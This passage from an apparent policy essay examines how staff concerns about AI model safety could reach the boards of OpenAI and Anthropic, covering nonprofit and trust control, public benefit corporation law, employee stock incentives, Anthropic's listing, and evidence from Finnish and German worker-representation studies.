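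OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, requires directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, according to the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). This rule also changes the calculation they are supposed to make. If the whole cost of delay in the worked example is lost profit, the directors should ignore the 60 and delay for any real chance of a serious flaw. In practice, they could argue that delay also harms the mission, for example by postponing medical benefits or letting a less careful rival take the lead. A staff vote at OpenAI would be most useful as evidence about the flaw, since the directors are already meant to disregard the money.

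The OpenAI Foundation can replace those directors. The chair of the Foundation's safety committee may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives all the information the directors regularly get, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The Foundation also has access to the company's employees, so it could ask the staff behind a petition to explain it in person. This would protect against a misleading summary by management.

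Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter later testified that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay, which is some evidence against Weissman's view. That evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew which models the committee had delayed and what the company would otherwise have done.

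### The trust above Anthropic's board

According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the company's directors but can't directly dismiss the chief executive. To stop a release, the trust would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which is slow when a model is due out in three weeks. The threat of replacing directors is better suited to dealing with a pattern of bad decisions.

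The trust could make the threat clearer by announcing that it will review how directors answered staff and public concerns before deciding whether to reappoint them. Proxy advisers already apply a rule like this to directors who ignore shareholder votes. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, may well care more about safety than the employees do, and in Levit and Malenko's model that difference would help.

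Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A petition could go to this committee, with a copy to the trust so that the trustees would know what the directors had read.

### Why public benefit law adds little

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns against other interests, including those of employees, users and everyone else. But under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe these people no duty based on those interests, so only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance.

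Those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, that was about $19 billion worth of stock. For a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. So 100 employees with $20,000 of Anthropic stock each could now reach the minimum together, though that would only let them bring the case.

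They would probably lose. The law treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Owning stock doesn't normally make a director's decision interested, even if a delay would reduce the stock's value.

A Delaware court applied this test in July 2026 to MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to students. The company was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors approved a rescue that let two lenders increase their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee should have sought the best price. The court dismissed the case, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to put the highest price above every other interest when control changes hands (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling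 Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The shareholders had accepted that the committee was independent and had not challenged how it balanced the other interests.

The ruling gives directors more freedom to listen to a safety concern, because shareholders would struggle to punish them for an informed decision to delay. This removes one excuse for ignoring stakeholders, but directors are just as free to refuse, and the law gives them little reason to listen.

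It may help modestly, because the protection covers only informed decisions. Greco and Guarnera therefore advise boards to show in their minutes that they considered each interest they must balance. A record of staff objections and the board's answers would be good evidence of that, so directors have a selfish reason to read the concerns, though not to agree with them.

A developer that is a public benefit corporation could also use a report it already has to write. At least every two years, it must tell its stockholders what objectives it set for the public benefit and for the people it affects, how it measured progress, and how well it did. Its bylaws can require the report to be yearly and public. To make its channel harder to abandon, the developer could require the report to list each qualifying concern and what happened to it. Shareholders could then enforce publication of that record,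 though they couldn't make the company follow the advice.

### Employees who own stock

Employees' stock can be valuable enough to influence how they would vote on safety. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each person could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million, so anyone who reached the limit owned at least $10 million in shares. The offer was based on a valuation of $61.5 billion, less than a fifteenth of Anthropic's valuation a year later.

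An employee with $10 million in stock loses $100,000 if a delay reduces the share price by 1%. That is a lot to lose by voting for a delay, though a single vote is unlikely to decide the matter. Employees waiting for shares to vest also have a reason to stay and keep quiet. Once they have sold enough to be rich, they can resign over a principle with less hardship, so the same pay may make junior staff cautious and long-serving staff outspoken.

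A developer could ask voters to state anonymously whether they hold a lot of stock, and publish each group's results separately. If employees with large holdings and those without both wanted a delay, the board couldn't easily blame self-interest. If only one group did, the board would have a reason to look more closely. The categories would have to be broad, because the results for a small group could reveal how its members had voted.

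### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. OpenAI may follow soon. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff the company would list in 2027, or earlier if growth held up.

Anyone can now buy voting shares in Anthropic, but those shares give the public little influence. Each carries one vote, while Founder LLC, a company controlled by seven co-founders, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including shareholder proposals. Its members decide by majority, so four people can defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. Anthropic warned that public investors can't change the outcome "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

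A shareholder proposal would still attract publicity. But someone who bought shares on the first day would have to wait at least a year before filing one, and by then the SEC may have abolished the rule that lets them do so.

Anthropic has also created Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders, which carry votes on a narrow set of matters and no right to profits. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported, before the listing, that employees would act as tie-breakers on some issues. This is the closest thing to a formal employee vote at a leading AI developer. If Anthropic extended these voting rights to include an advisory vote on safety, employees could vote because they worked there, regardless of how much ordinary stock they owned.

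The Class E shares depend on the founders, however. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes back the founders' special share and the employees' shares without payment. If a staff vote on safety also ended when the founders left, employees would lose it when new leaders might most need oversight.

Once a company is listed, its share price also reflects investors' reactions to its caution every trading day. If the price falls after a delay, executives and staff see the loss at once, but they can't see the harm they avoided. In its SEC filing, Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, even if that hurts shareholders. Its founders, who have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, can also ignore a falling price more easily than most chief executives.

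Being listed also gives staff warnings some extra legal weight. Investors can sue a company that misleads them about important risks. Anthropic's filing describes its risks over about 94 pages, including a catastrophic incident too costly to insure. If the company later told investors that a model's safeguards were adequate after most of its safety staff had told the board they weren't, the staff's warning could become evidence against the company. Securities law also complicates the channel, because news that staff oppose a major release could move the share price. The company would have to restrict who sees a petition and stop those people from trading on it.

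### Workers' voice in Finland and Germany

Studies of worker representation offer some evidence on whether companies act on advice they can refuse. The best evidence comes from Finland, where from 1991 a law gave employees of firms with at least 150 workers the right to be represented in management. Firms and employees could negotiate the details. If they failed to agree, the employees got 20% of the seats on a board or management group, and the firm chose which one. Most representatives joined the management team, where they could speak at meetings but almost never vote.

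*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compares firms that were above the 150-worker line in 1988 with those below it, before and after the reform. The two groups followed parallel trends until the law took effect, so a later gap probably came from the law. By early 1992, 81% of firms with 150 to 199 workers had set up representation or were planning to.

German stock corporations long had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. The workers' representatives could vote, but the shareholders' representatives could outvote them. In August 1994, a reform ended this requirement for new companies with up to 500 employees, while older ones had to keep the worker seats. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded within two years on either side of the change.

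| | Finland, from 1991 | Germany, before and after August 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| What workers had | Mostly a right to attend and speak | One-third of supervisory board seats |
| Output per worker | About 7% higher | 2–8% higher |
| Wages | About 2% higher, barely distinguishable from no change | No clear effect; the study rules out a wage premium above 4% |
| Profitability | No effect on profit margins | No clear effect |
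| Other results | 14% fewer workers lost their jobs involuntarily and became non-employed; no clear effect on resignations or sickness | More investment in buildings and equipment |

The Finnish productivity result is encouraging but uncertain, as the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The result on job losses is more relevant to a non-binding voice, because representatives had no formal role in layoffs, yet their firms dismissed fewer people during a deep recession. Harju and colleagues suggest that consultation or shared information may have let workers influence these decisions.

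Workers' influence didn't reach much further. In a 2020 survey of 111 representatives, up to 40% thought they had some influence over improving working conditions, but fewer than 5% thought they could affect strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. One representative said in an interview that "everything comes already decided". Releasing a frontier model is much more like a production decision than like improving working conditions.

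The closest measure to safety in either study is how often workers fell ill, and having representatives in management made no measurable difference to it. That isn't promising, but Finnish workplaces with at least ten employees already had to elect a health and safety representative, which may have left little for the new representatives to improve. Neither study measured harm to customers or the public, so neither can show whether a staff channel would make an AI model safer.

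The studies are better evidence against the common fear that giving workers a say makes companies slow and unprofitable. An early version of the German study found that companies with workers on the board had 40 to 50% more long-term capital, according to NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020). That is good for a manufacturer, but at an AI developer it might mean that employees would support building more data centres, which isn't obviously the cautious choice.

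The setting matters too. Most of the German companies had fewer than 500 employees, and Finnish workers already had unions and other representatives. An AI developer is growing faster, takes much larger risks with other people's safety, and pays its staff partly in stock. Harju and colleagues also cite experiments in Indian garment factories and Chinese manufacturing, where companies used tools such as anonymous surveys instead of representatives. These tools did make workers more satisfied and less likely to quit, which is a reason to try a direct staff vote before setting up a council.

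### Does a channel mainly buy legitimacy?

Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes give companies legitimacy and cost far less than complying with regulation after a crisis, being broken up by antitrust authorities or losing the public's trust. Critics of advisory channels can use the same argument, because it could also lead a cynical executive to set up a channel purely to avoid regulation. Politicians might then leave the developer alone because it already consults the public, even if the consultation never changes a release.

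The theory supports the critics when a company loses nothing by ignoring the vote, since it still gains goodwill from holding one. A yearly report listing many requests the company agreed to wouldn't show that the vote had influence, because the company might have planned all those changes anyway. Meta's high rate of accepting its Oversight Board's advice has the same weakness as evidence.

A developer could answer the charge by giving an outside auditor its planned release date, tests and safeguards before a staff vote. The auditor would later publish which of these had changed, leaving out anything dangerous to disclose. Some changes would have other causes, but outsiders could at least tell whether a supposed concession had already been planned. If a company only ever changed the wording of its policies, it would struggle to show that the channel had influence.

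The other main objection, from people who take the danger seriously, is that a channel might slow the one developer careful enough to adopt it while its rivals reach dangerous capabilities first. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. On that view, a two-week delay at Anthropic could make the world less safe.

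Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. This is a serious argument against some delays, but every developer can make it about the others. Employees are well placed to judge whether their own company is as responsible as it claims, because they can see how much it spends on safety and what it does with bad test results. Many requests, such as testing for one more risk or hiring more safety staff, also wouldn't slow the company much, and a developer worth a trillion dollars can afford them.

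A channel could help a careful company find out whether a requested delay is worthwhile. The people who tested a model may know about a problem that their managers left out of a summary. The company loses a few days if the concern is unfounded, but if the concern is valid, it avoids an accident that would set it back much further and might give its rivals the lead anyway.

A public record could also ease the race between companies. Suppose two developers each offer to slow down if the other does, but neither can see inside the other, so both suspect cheating. If staff at both companies can raise concerns that their boards must answer publicly, each company has a better chance of learning that the other has broken its word. Ovadya and colleagues make the related point that democratic processes can help an organisation signal good intentions and make its behaviour more stable. The signal does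 little if only one company sends it, so developers that already promise to slow down together could also agree to adopt the same channel.

A company that wants people to believe its promise to listen can create the penalty itself. Its bylaws could require an outside evaluator to review, at the company's expense, any board decision to reject a request backed by most of the voting staff. Executives would lose part of that year's bonus unless the evaluator found the refusal reasonable. The board could still refuse, but the penalty would fall mainly on bad refusals, whereas resignations and bad publicity can also hurt a board that was right.
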